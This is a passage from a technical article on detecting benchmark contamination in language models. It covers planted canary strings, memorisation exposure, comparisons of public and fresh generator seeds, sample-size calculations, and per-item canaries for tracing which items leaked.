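When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, but in Singh's experiment the advantage survived rewording. The difference may be that Singh's models only had to connect a code with one of four values, whereas a model that solves a MATH problem from memory has to reproduce the whole solution. Random sampling also disrupted the memorised solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues picked each token at random according to its probability, instead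 of always taking the most likely one, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

### Timing, neighbours and copying

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted random four-digit codes in their models' fine-tuning data. They then ranked each code among all 10,000 possibilities by the probability the model assigned to it. They report the result as exposure, log2(10,000) minus log2(rank). A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked 5,000th, about what chance would give, has an exposure of 1.

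When each code appeared eight times in training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the typical code ranked about 625th. When each appeared 16 times, the typical code ranked first, and the model could often write it out.

These figures depended on when in training the codes appeared. The typical code ranked about 1,040th when its eight appearances came in the first fifth of training and about 90th when they came in the last fifth, presumably because the model had less time to forget it.

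Planting codes later in training does not always improve their rank, though. In many training runs, the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, shrinks towards the end. When a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with a shrinking learning rate, codes planted early typically ranked about 23rd, and codes planted late ranked about 4,000th.

A code's rank also depended on how often other codes appeared in the training data. When every code appeared four times in GPT-OSS-20B's training data, the typical one ranked about 970th. When some of the other codes appeared more often, the codes with four appearances typically ranked first. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not establish why. Perhaps the model learns from the frequent codes that this kind of text ends in a code, which makes the rarer codes easier to memorize. If pretraining works in the same way, the chance of detecting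 one benchmark's canary may depend on which other canaries are in the training data.

Bordt and Pawelczyk looked for similar interactions between their ten experiments and found none. They did find them between benchmarks, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised the score on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

In some of Schwarzschild and colleagues' runs, the training input already contained the code, so the model only had to copy it. After 64 appearances in these runs, GPT-OSS-20B still ranked the typical code close to chance when the researchers hid it. When the training input did not contain the code, 16 appearances were enough to put the typical code first.

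Some benchmarks print a shared canary beside every question. After the first copy in a file, a model can predict the later ones from the earlier text. A file with 100 copies may therefore leave a much weaker trace in the model than 100 separate documents with one copy each. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so this still needs testing in pretraining.

### From fine-tuning to finished models

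Fine-tuning on a test set is much easier to detect than a leak into pretraining data. Cheng and colleagues say that DyePack detects both, but they tested only fine-tuning. In their hardest test, they mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from BBH, totaling 1.6 million tokens. The contaminated models matched five to eight of the eight triggers. Even five matches have a false positive rate of only 0.043%, but commercial models train on trillions of tokens, and nobody knows how many triggers would still match at that scale. The researchers write that they lacked the resources to try even 10 to 20 billion tokens.

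Huang and colleagues also leave pretraining to future work. Sander and colleagues pretrained their models, but on 10 billion tokens, and the last contaminated step came three-quarters of the way through training.

Training usually continues after a leak, which can weaken the signal. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on fresh text diluted the effect of the leaked MATH problems. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems, which are separate from the test problems, made clean models better at predicting the test solutions but made heavily contaminated models worse at it.

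In these cases, the unfair advantage shrank along with the evidence. A model could also lose the evidence but keep the advantage, which would be more worrying. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, report that training a contaminated model further to improve its reasoning can make existing detection methods less reliable while most of the score inflation remains. The ten methods they tested look for signs of memorised questions and answers and do not use planted triggers, so it is still unknown whether DyePack's signal would survive such training.

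## Public seeds compared with fresh seeds

The publisher of a generated benchmark can check for contamination without planting a signal. The program that generates the benchmark can produce any number of items of the same kind, so the publisher can test a model on both the published items and new ones. A model that does much better on the published items may have seen them in training.

### How a seed becomes an answer table

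Suppose a program writes arithmetic questions about a shop. Its pseudo-random generator produces the numbers 12 and 35 from the seed 7. The program inserts them into a template, "How much do 12 pens cost at 35 cents each?", and multiplies them to get the reference answer, 420 cents, so nobody has to solve the question. The seed 8 produces 9 and 48, and the answer is 432 cents.

Anyone with the program can run it for seeds 0 to 999 and save the questions and answers in a table. If the benchmark always uses those seeds, its questions never change. During the test, a model can look up the answer by the question's text, without seeing the seed.

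Sometimes a benchmark's publisher has already made the answer table. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about topology, generates its items from fixed seeds and stores the seed in every record. For its reasoning tasks, the record also contains the question and the reference answer.

### Why separate public seeds do not help

Generating 1,000 items from 1,000 separate public seeds takes about the same amount of work as generating them from one seed. Somebody just runs the program 1,000 times and gets one item each time, instead of running it once and getting all of them. They don't have to guess the seeds, because they can look them up, like BrowseComp's published key.

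Separate seeds can still be predicted when a program calculates them from a public master seed. *AgentLSD* (2026), which adds misleading clues to security exercises for AI agents, derives each instance's seed from a global seed, a template name, the instance's number and the number of retries. All the seeds can differ, but anyone with the global seed and the program can recompute them.

A secret master seed protects the items. If the program hashes the master seed together with each item's number, the publisher can release the seed of item 1 without exposing item 2. If it instead adds the item's number to the master seed, anyone with one released seed can work out all the others.

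The secret seed also has to be long, and 32 bits are not enough. If generating a question takes a millisecond, someone who has seen one question can try every 32-bit seed in about 50 days on one core, or just over an hour on 1,000 cores, and then generate the rest of the test.

*TeamBench* reserves seeds 5 and above for its hidden leaderboard, but its generators are public, so anyone can run them with seed 5. For protection, the leaderboard instead draws new seeds at each submission from a private random state.

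| Seeds | Can someone tabulate the answers before the test? |
|---|---|
| One public seed for all items | Yes, by running the program once |
| A separate public seed for each item | Yes, by running the program once per item |
| Separate seeds derived from a public master seed | Yes, after recomputing the seeds |
| Fresh secret seeds | Only by guessing the seeds or listing every possible item |

Listing every possible item is sometimes easy. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) drew eight new versions of each of 41 types of electrical engineering task. All eight were different for 40 of the types, but the task of locating a fault in a network gave only four different versions because the network has few places where a fault can occur. An attacker could prepare an answer for each place without knowing the seed.

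### PARAMETR-Bench

*PARAMETR-Bench* (2026), by the particle physicist Theiner, tests whether publishing seeds and their data gives later models a measurable advantage. In its tasks, an AI agent analyses simulated scientific data. In one, the agent uses the light of galaxies in an imaginary universe to estimate how fast that universe is expanding. For each seed, the program draws new true values and inserts them into a list of grading criteria. One criterion might be that the agent's value for a galaxy's redshift is within 0.0005 of the true value. Another model then marks each criterion as passed or failed.

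In May 2026, Theiner tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro on four tasks, with four public seeds and four private ones. Each model therefore had 16 public and 16 private instances, with about 1,900 graded criteria in each set. The best models scored around 50% to 70%, so scores could still rise later.

Theiner describes the two sets as statistically equivalent at the time of this baseline test because the same generator produced both at the same difficulty setting. The equivalence holds for how the sets were generated, but two samples of 16 can still differ in difficulty by chance.

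Theiner then posted the public instances on Hugging Face to maximize the chance that developers would train on them. The folders are sorted by task and seed and contain the input files, the prompts and the grading criteria with the correct answers, so they are in effect an answer table indexed by seed. Publishing the seeds alone would probably not have been enough, because a crawler is much more likely to copy a file than to run a program.

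The follow-up has to wait until developers have trained new models, and Theiner plans it for about a year after the first test. If a new model scores higher on the public instances than on the private ones, it may have trained on the published data.

But a leak might not raise the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* that longer solutions are exponentially harder to memorise. A PARAMETR-Bench instance averages about 120 criteria, so a model that remembers a few of the published numbers would gain little.

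Theiner writes that finding no gap between public and fresh seeds would be evidence that the design resists contamination even after direct exposure. This claim is too strong, because the lack of a gap could also mean that no developer collected the files or that the experiment was too small. Fine-tuning an open model on the public instances would show whether the comparison can detect a known leak.

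### How many instances the comparison needs

Suppose that each instance is an independent pass-or-fail trial, and that a model passes 50% of the fresh instances and 60% of the public ones. The number of instances needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives about 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the publisher needs about 390 instances per group.

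PARAMETR-Bench has 1,900 criteria per set, but they are not independent. If an agent misreads an image at the start of an analysis, many of its later numbers will be wrong too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of criteria by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of criteria per instance and ρ is the correlation between two criteria in the same instance. If ρ is 0.2, the 1,900 criteria are equivalent to only about 77 independent ones. They are equivalent to 390 or more only if ρ is about 0.03 or less.

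In the extreme case, all the criteria in an instance pass or fail together, so each group has only 16 results. If a model passed 8 of the 16 private instances, it would have to pass at least 15 of the 16 public ones for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Passing 14 would give a p-value of 0.054 in Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples.

In practice each instance gets a percentage score, which is more informative than a pass or fail. With 16 instances per group, the experiment can reliably detect gaps no smaller than about one standard deviation of those scores. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a leak has to raise the average public score by about 20 points to be reliably detected. Detecting a 10-point rise would take about 63 instances per group.

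Theiner's pilot suggests that scores vary a lot. On a single seed, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% with a limit of 10 turns and 65% with a limit of 15, although extra turns should not have hurt it. Part of the variation arises because some instances are harder than others. Theiner could remove much of that part by comparing a new model's gap with older models' gaps on the same instances.

That requires keeping the same private instances, which become less private each time someone tests a commercial model on them. New private seeds would avoid this, but Theiner would then have to retest the older models.

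### Gaps without contamination

A model can score higher on public items without having trained on them. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well agents use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. The models' public scores ranged from 0.8 points below their private scores to 9.6 points above. Nearly every model did better on the public tasks, perhaps because they were slightly easier. But a difference in difficulty would not explain as well why the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to look more closely, not as evidence of contamination.

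A baseline makes such gaps easier to interpret. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, compares 13 models' scores on its public part and its permanently private part. The scores differed by at most 0.16 points. If a new model later scores several points higher on the public part, a difference in difficulty between the parts is unlikely to explain it.

Developers can also cause a gap by choosing the version of a model with the best public score. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from a Kaggle competition. The entry with the best public score among those compared, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private items. Another entry had a middling public score but the best private score, 0.860. Choosing by public score would have favoured the wrong entry even if neither had trained on the test items.

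Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can change scores on coding tests by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. Researchers should therefore run public and fresh items on the same machines, with the same limits and preferably at the same time.

### Items with new numbers

Several recent studies have compared existing items with regenerated ones. *QEncodeBench* (Che, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing small quantum circuits, and compares results on its 480 core tasks with results on 126 fresh ones from a separate range of seeds. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 10.0% of the core tasks and 9.5% of the fresh ones. With reasoning on, it solved 45.4% and 52.4%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with 126 fresh tasks the comparison could reliably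 detect only gaps of about 14 points or more.

Trashchenkov likewise found no advantage for public tasks. OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 0.973 on 41 public tasks and 0.995 on 41 fresh ones, and two other agents did slightly better on the fresh tasks. But agents that solve nearly every fresh task have little to gain from memorising the public ones, so this benchmark would reveal a leak only in weaker agents. The tasks in both studies were also new, and models had had little time to train on them, so the results are useful mainly as baselines.

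Old competition problems are more likely to have leaked. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) changes the numbers, variables and wording of problems from a university mathematics competition. It cites an earlier variant of the MATH benchmark that used new numbers, on which models also did significantly worse than on the original.

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turns problems from American school competitions into templates and generates up to five versions of each. Its loose score is the average over all versions, and its strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every version. The table shows some of the paper's percentages for one of the competitions, the 2023 AMC.

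| Model | Original problems | New versions, loose | New versions, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score, on which the six smaller models lost an average of 47.9% of their original score. But the strict score would fall even for a model that had never seen the problems. Such a model with a 60% chance of solving each version would solve all five only about 8% of the time. The loose score is the fairer measure of memorisation, and on it the six models lost about 15%.

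Harder numbers could explain part of that smaller loss, but there is separate evidence that some of these models had seen competition problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 63.8% of 500 MATH problems correctly after reading only the first 80% of each question. Some of the problems can be solved without the missing words, but probably not most of them.

### Reworded questions and reshuffled options

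A publisher without a generator can still reword the questions or change the order of the answer options. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 such changes, including translations, typos, extra wrong options and new questions modelled on the old ones. They took ten models that showed no sign of contamination, fine-tuned them on five benchmarks, and then tested them on altered versions.

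For each change, they measured how often a model's result on an altered question (right or wrong) stayed the same after the fine-tuning. If a change removes the benefit of memorisation, few results should differ. None of the 20 changes did significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unaltered. A change that fails this demanding standard may still help on some benchmarks.

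Sun and colleagues point out that researchers also need the score of an uncontaminated model, because altered questions may be harder. Yao and colleagues had no uncontaminated version of each model to compare with.

Reshuffling the options so that the correct one moves from C to A exposes a model that has memorised the letter, but not one that has memorised the answer's text, such as "tungsten".

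The order of the options can also be evidence of contamination. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a 2024 method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to a question with its options in different orders. If the published order has the highest probability, the model may have memorised the question.

Four options have 24 possible orders. If the publisher shuffled each item's options separately and at random, a clean model should give the published order the highest probability for about one item in 24. The shuffling seed can be public, because the calculation depends only on the order being random. If the publisher instead listed numerical options from smallest to largest, even a clean model might give the published order the highest probability more often. Ten options have about 3.6 million orders, so the method takes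 much more computation and researchers have to test a sample of the orders.

### Training on the generator

A developer can run a public generator millions of times and train a model on the results. The model then improves on both public and fresh items, so comparing its scores on the two does not reveal this training.

*BeyondBench* regards learning a general method from similar problems as genuine learning, and claims to resist only the memorisation of exact items. That is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test how well a model solves Sudoku puzzles, but practice on the generator inflates the score as a measure of general reasoning. *TeamBench* warns that new seeds do not remove this broader kind of contamination.

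Practice does not always help, though. *MatheMagic* (2025) generates arithmetic problems with altered rules. Models trained on such problems learned superficial patterns but did not get better at inferring the rules from examples.

### Publishing the seeds after the test

*EnigmaForge* (2026), which generates mystery stories with a hidden question, argues that "nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed." The generator can be public, but the next seed does need to stay secret, because an agent that knew it and could run programs during the test could use the generator to produce the answers.

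*A²utoLPBench* (2026), a generator of optimisation problems, recommends choosing a range of seeds after a model's training data ends, and says that the resulting problems cannot have been in the data. But somebody may already have generated and posted the problems from those seeds, especially if the range is an obvious one such as 0 to 999. Choosing seeds at random from a very large range avoids this.

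A publisher can let outsiders check the results by publishing the hash of a long random seed before the test, much as Nusrat did for the MedPhysBench items, and releasing the seed afterwards. Anyone can then check that the seed matches the hash, regenerate the items and check the answers.

A dishonest publisher could try many seeds before publishing a hash and keep one that favours a particular model. To prevent this, the publisher can combine the seed with a public random number that nobody knows in advance, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

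Checking the answers is worthwhile because generators make mistakes. In one of Trashchenkov's fresh tasks, all three agents correctly located the same fault, but the grading program marked them wrong. The program that produced the reference answer had the same error as the grader, so comparing the two could not have revealed it.

A grader that draws its test inputs from a published seed has another weakness, because someone could write a program to pass those particular inputs. Che and colleagues avoid relying on such inputs by checking every accepted circuit exhaustively.

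To repeat a test, outsiders need to know the software environment as well as the seed. Ghaderi (2026) found in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks fully identified the environment the agents ran in.

Trashchenkov points out that a seed is no longer fresh once the publisher releases it. The next round then needs a new seed, so scores from different rounds are not directly comparable unless the publisher retests some older models. The released items can still serve as the public set for the next comparison, and their original scores provide a baseline from before anyone could train on the items.

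## What a separate canary for each item would change

A publisher could put a different random string beside each question to help identify which items a model saw. A canary string shared by all the items cannot do this. Comparing public items with fresh ones cannot either, though it can show that a model gained from the published set. Nobody appears to have released a benchmark with a separate canary for each item. The nearest proposal is in *The benchmark leak* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, which suggests a new canary for every release of a private test. That could reveal which version leaked, but not which items.

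Separate canaries would make filtering harder and tests of finished models more informative.

### Filtering needs a register

With a shared canary, a developer needs only one rule to filter training data, and that rule also removes benchmarks the developer has never heard of if they include the same string. If every item has its own canary, the developer has to add 1,000 strings to the filter list to exclude a 1,000-item benchmark, and can't do so without knowing that the benchmark exists.

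A long list of canaries would be easy to store and search. Ten million canaries of 32 hexadecimal digits take up 160 megabytes in binary, and a program can look up a string about as quickly in a long list as in a short one. Persuading publishers to send their canaries to a common register, and developers to use it, would be harder.

No such register seems to exist for benchmarks. *RaMark* (2026), a method for watermarking generated tables of data, simulates a similar service in which 100,000 data owners each register a secret key. The simulation assumes that the owners take part, so it isn't evidence that benchmark publishers would.

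If a crawler collected a register published in plain text, a model could learn the canaries without seeing any items. Publishers could avoid this by registering only the hash of each canary. A developer would then hash every string of 32 hexadecimal digits in a document and look up each result in the register. The hashes would not need salts, because a random string of that length is too hard to guess.

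A developer could also let publishers search the training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes Data Portraits, a tool by Marone and Van Durme that records training data in a Bloom filter, a compact index that can be used to check whether a text is probably in a collection without storing the text. With such an index, a publisher could look up all 1,000 canaries and count how many were in the training data. The count would be more accurate than any test of the finished model, but the developer would have to provide the index.

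### A shared prefix with a unique ending

A two-part canary would make a register unnecessary in most cases. Suppose again that the BIG-bench string is 7f3c91. A geography benchmark could give its first item the canary 7f3c91-e04b77 and its second 7f3c91-19ad5c. Real strings would be much longer. Developers would filter for the prefix, and the publisher would use the endings to test finished models.

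*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that many benchmarks already use canaries that extend the BIG-bench string. To adopt this design, they would only have to vary the ending from item to item.

What still works after somebody copies an item depends on which parts of the canary they keep.

| Parts in the copy | Does a filter for the prefix remove it? | If a model trains on it, can the publisher test for that item? |
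|---|---|---|
| Prefix and ending | Yes | Yes |
| Prefix only | Yes | No |
| Ending only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

If someone copying an item removes only the canary's prefix, a developer can still detect the ending by checking the text against a register. But people who remove a canary probably delete the whole line, which leaves neither part to detect.

The separate canary endings would be more useful when a developer does not filter by canary. Google, for example, filters by question text. If a Gemini model recognised the canary endings for 50 particular items, Google would know to search for copies of those items that its filter had missed.

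### The rank test

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a way to measure whether a model has memorised a random string, by ranking it among the strings that could have been in its place. For a benchmark item, the test would work as follows:

1. Before releasing the item, the publisher draws its ending at random.
2. To test a model, the publisher draws m decoys in the same way and keeps them unpublished.
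3. The publisher gives the model the question and the prefix, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each possible ending.
4. The publisher ranks the m + 1 endings from most to least probable.

The publisher drew the real ending in the same way as the m decoys, so if the model never saw it, each of the m + 1 strings is equally likely to come first. The real ending comes first with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 1% with 99 decoys, and is among the first k with probability k/(m + 1). Counting ties against the real ending can only lower these probabilities.

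As with DyePack's random answers, the model's own preferences do not matter, because they had no influence on the draw.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, on the condition that publishing the string does not affect the rest of the training data. To show why this matters, they imagine that J. K. Rowling drew the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books.

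People quote the BIG-bench canary in blog posts and other benchmarks, so a model may have seen it without seeing BIG-bench itself. Hardly anyone has a reason to quote the ending of item 417 on its own, so if a model ranked that ending first, it would be better evidence that the model saw item 417.

### One result or a thousand

A shared canary gives a single result for the whole benchmark. That result can be strong evidence, because the publisher can compare the canary with a million decoys instead of 99. But it cannot show how many items leaked, and it depends on one random draw. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) warns of a similar risk with watermarks, where a "spuriously hot" key can cause a false positive.

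Separate canaries for N items give N results. For a clean model, the number of canaries that rank first follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability 1/(m + 1).

In a benchmark with 1,000 items and 99 decoys for each, a clean model should rank about 10 of the real canaries ahead of all their decoys, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. If 300 items leaked and the model ranks each of their canaries first 10% of the time, while the other 700 stay at chance, the expected count rises to 37, which is more than eight standard deviations above the clean model's average.

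| Items | Number | Chance of ranking first | Expected first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Not leaked | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 37 |

The total of 37 is more than eight standard deviations above 10. A clean model would reach it about once in 30 billion tests, so the publisher can be sure there was a leak.

The publisher can't be sure about any particular item, though. About 7 of the 37 are clean items that came first by luck, and about 270 leaked items did not come first. Removing the 37 would leave nine-tenths of the leaked items in the test.

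Results for groups of items are more reliable. If a paper printed 100 of the questions with their canaries, and the model trained on that paper, about 10 of the 100 canaries would rank first instead of one. The publisher could then trace the leak to the paper, which a shared canary would not allow.

The test is weaker for small benchmarks. If 30 of 100 items leaked, about four canaries would rank first, but at least four would also rank first about 2% of the time with a clean model.

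The publisher also has to draw separate decoys for each item. With one set of 99 decoys for all 1,000 items, a clean model would still have 10 first places on average, but many canaries would rank first together if the set happened to contain only strings to which the model assigns low probability. If the publisher scored the strings without their questions, a clean model would reach 37 first places about 3% of the time, compared with once in 30 billion tests with separate decoys. STAMP's false alarms had a similar cause, since all the questions in one version shared a watermark key.

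Privacy researchers already plant many canaries and test each one separately. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small language models for computer security teams, planted 20 invented identifiers, such as network addresses, in 3,000 real records. Each identifier appeared 10 times and was compared with its own pool of 100 variants.

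### How much of the benchmark leaked

The number of first places does not by itself reveal how many items leaked. Let f be the share of items that leaked, and q the probability that a leaked item's canary ranks first. The expected share of first places is

fq + (1 − f)/(m + 1).

With 99 decoys and 37 first places out of 1,000, this gives f × (q − 0.01) = 0.027, which has many solutions. If the model memorised every leaked canary perfectly, about 27 items leaked. If leaked canaries rank first 10% of the time, 300 items leaked, and if they rank first 3.7% of the time, all 1,000 leaked.

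To choose between these, the publisher needs to know how often canaries rank first when the model has definitely seen them. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for the clean share of a dataset:

clean share = (μ₁ − μ) / (μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ is the average score of texts known to be in the training data, μ₀ is the average for texts known not to be, and μ is the average for the dataset in question. If each canary scores 1 for a first place and 0 otherwise, the clean share in the example is (0.10 − 0.037)/(0.10 − 0.01), or 70%. Even if the publisher knew the 10% exactly, chance variation would leave a 95% range of about 17% to 43% for the leaked share.

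The paper suggests finding known training texts in public datasets or among texts the model can reproduce word for word. Texts from the second source would be misleading here because the model has memorized them unusually well. If their canaries ranked first in half of cases, the publisher would estimate that 55 items had leaked instead of 300.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, do without known training examples. They treat the scores of a set of images as a mixture of scores for seen and unseen images, and estimate the proportion of each from the shape of the mixture. To get unseen images for comparison, they used a different image generator to rework the originals, then corrected for the traces it left. For one model and a set of 1,000 images, the estimates were off by about six percentage points on average.

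Decoys would make the comparison easier, because they are unseen strings of the right kind. But image generators usually train on each picture many times, while a language model may train on a leaked item only once or twice. The scores for seen and unseen strings would then overlap much more, and the estimate would be less accurate.

The publisher could also count how many canaries rank in the top 10, because leaked canaries that miss first place probably still rank higher than average. With a clean model, about 100 of the 1,000 would reach the top 10.

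Researchers often report exposure scores, but averaging them needs more care. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, warns that exposure can be confusing when combined across canaries. A typical unseen canary has an exposure of about 1, but with 99 decoys the average over many unseen canaries is about 1.4. A publisher who expected an average of 1 would wrongly suspect a clean model. The publisher should choose a measure before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the most striking would raise the false positive rate.

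### Fewer copies of each string

The main drawback of separate canaries is that each one appears less often in a model's training data. If 20 websites copy a whole benchmark of 1,000 items, a shared canary appears 20,000 times but each separate canary only 20 times.

These numbers overstate the loss, because repetitions within one document make a canary only a little easier to detect. Wei and colleagues found two long hashes that were hard to detect in BLOOM even though they occurred many times in its training data, because the repetitions were in the same document. With either design, the 20 websites provide only 20 documents. The loss from using separate canaries is much larger when people post single items. A thousand forum posts about different items would contain a shared canary 1,000 times and each separate canary once.

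Longer strings could make up for some of this. Wei and colleagues found that some hashes of 128 hexadecimal digits were very easy to detect after as few as 12 occurrences, whereas hashes of 32 digits, the usual length of a canary, needed more than 100. A model's average loss varies less among long random strings than among short ones, so a small effect of training is easier to see. Wei and colleagues also found that, in small models, several independent random strings in the same training data barely made one another harder to detect. A publisher could therefore plant 1,000 of them, although they did not test nearly so many.

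Bordt and Pawelczyk came closest to testing separate canaries in pretraining. They added canaries to the ends of thousands of conversations. With random tokens, they could clearly distinguish these conversations from unseen ones only after 16 repetitions, even with 32 tokens added. Rare tokens worked better, but all 4,000 conversations in a group ended with the same rare token, so it appeared thousands of times in the training data. The rare-token result is therefore better evidence about shared canaries than about separate ones.

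Fine-tuning produced similar results. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an invented series of monthly values. Each value belonged to one date, much as a separate canary belongs to one item. The table shows how often the model gave the correct value the highest probability among the candidates. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Mentions of each value in the data | Correct value ranked first |
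|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 93% |

The model went through the data eight times, so it saw even the values with one mention eight times without any clear effect.

Other methods also work poorly on text that a model has rarely seen. *Excess Separability* cites a test that checks a model's internal activations for contamination. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the test scored 54.0 for texts seen once and 51.9 for texts seen twice.

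The 10% in the worked example is therefore optimistic for an item that leaked onto a single obscure page, but more plausible for one that circulated in a dozen or more copies. If leaked canaries ranked first only 2% of the time, a leak of 300 items would give 13 first places, well within the normal range for a clean model. A leak of all 1,000 would give 20, about three standard deviations above the 10 expected from a clean model.

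As a compromise, the publisher could divide the items into groups and give each group its own canary. With 20 groups of 50, the publisher would get 20 results, and forum posts about different items in a group would repeat the same canary. DyePack involves a similar choice between many trigger phrases and many questions for each phrase.

### Models that return only text

The rank test needs token probabilities, which companies often do not let outsiders see. Asking the model to write the canary is a poor substitute. In Kotawala's best run with five mentions, the correct value ranked first for 29 of 30 dates, but the model wrote it for only five of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues measure recitation separately because a model does not always produce the code that ranks first among the candidates.

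A multiple-choice quiz might work better. In Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025), a model has to pick the original test item from a list that includes three versions with altered words. A model that had never seen the item might still choose the original because it reads more naturally. Random strings would remove that clue. The publisher could show each question with its real canary and three decoys, in random order, and ask the model which string belongs to the question.

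A clean model would choose correctly by chance for about 250 of 1,000 items, with a standard deviation of 14. If 300 items had leaked and the model chose correctly for 40% of those, its total would be about 295, more than three standard deviations above 250. Nobody appears to have tried this with canaries, and a model that has only weakly memorised a string may not be able to pick it out in a quiz.

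Testing a commercial model also sends the canaries and decoys to its owner. If the owner trains on the test records, the next model may recognise the canaries even if its training data contained no leaked copy of the benchmark. New decoys would not solve this, because the model would have been trained on the canaries but not on the new decoys. The publisher could hold back some items' canaries for later tests.

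Huang and colleagues' word-pair watermark avoids this problem, because the publisher never has to show the model the secret pairs. But it gives one result for the whole benchmark, so it cannot show which items leaked.

### A different canary for each recipient

A publisher who shares a private test with several organisations could put different canaries in each organisation's copy. If tests later showed that a model had memorised the canaries from one copy, the publisher would know that copy had leaked.

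Researchers have tried this with web pages. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes 20 website templates, each with 10 blanks. The researchers' server filled the blanks with different values for each visiting program and recorded which program received which values. They then asked chatbots about the websites. If an answer contained one of the values, they could identify the program that had supplied the page.

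No comparable trial with a benchmark seems to exist, and one would probably be harder. The chatbot can repeat a value that a web page states as a fact, but a benchmark canary is meaningless and a model may memorise it only weakly. The rank test could still detect weak memorisation. Suppose ten organisations receive the same 1,000 items with different endings, and for each item the publisher ranks the ten endings together with 90 decoys. An organisation's endings should rank first for about 10 items if its copy did not leak, and for about 37 if it leaked to the same extent as in the earlier example.

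The decoys are essential. If the publisher gave each organisation only one canary and ranked the ten against each other, one would always come first, even if nothing had leaked.

With many recipients, the publisher also needs a stricter threshold. *RaMark*'s simulated service compares a suspicious dataset with all 100,000 registered keys and takes the highest score. If each innocent key had a one in 1,000 chance of matching, about 100 would match. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the publisher would need a threshold that each innocent key has only a one in 10 million chance of passing.

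Such a test identifies the copy that leaked, but not the person responsible, because someone may have stolen the file from an organisation that handled it carefully. Two recipients can also compare their copies, find the strings that differ and delete them.

A watermark in the wording would be harder to remove. Sander and colleagues used a different watermark key for each benchmark, and a publisher could also use a different key for each recipient. The recipients would then test models on slightly different questions, so the publisher would have to check that the versions were equally difficult.
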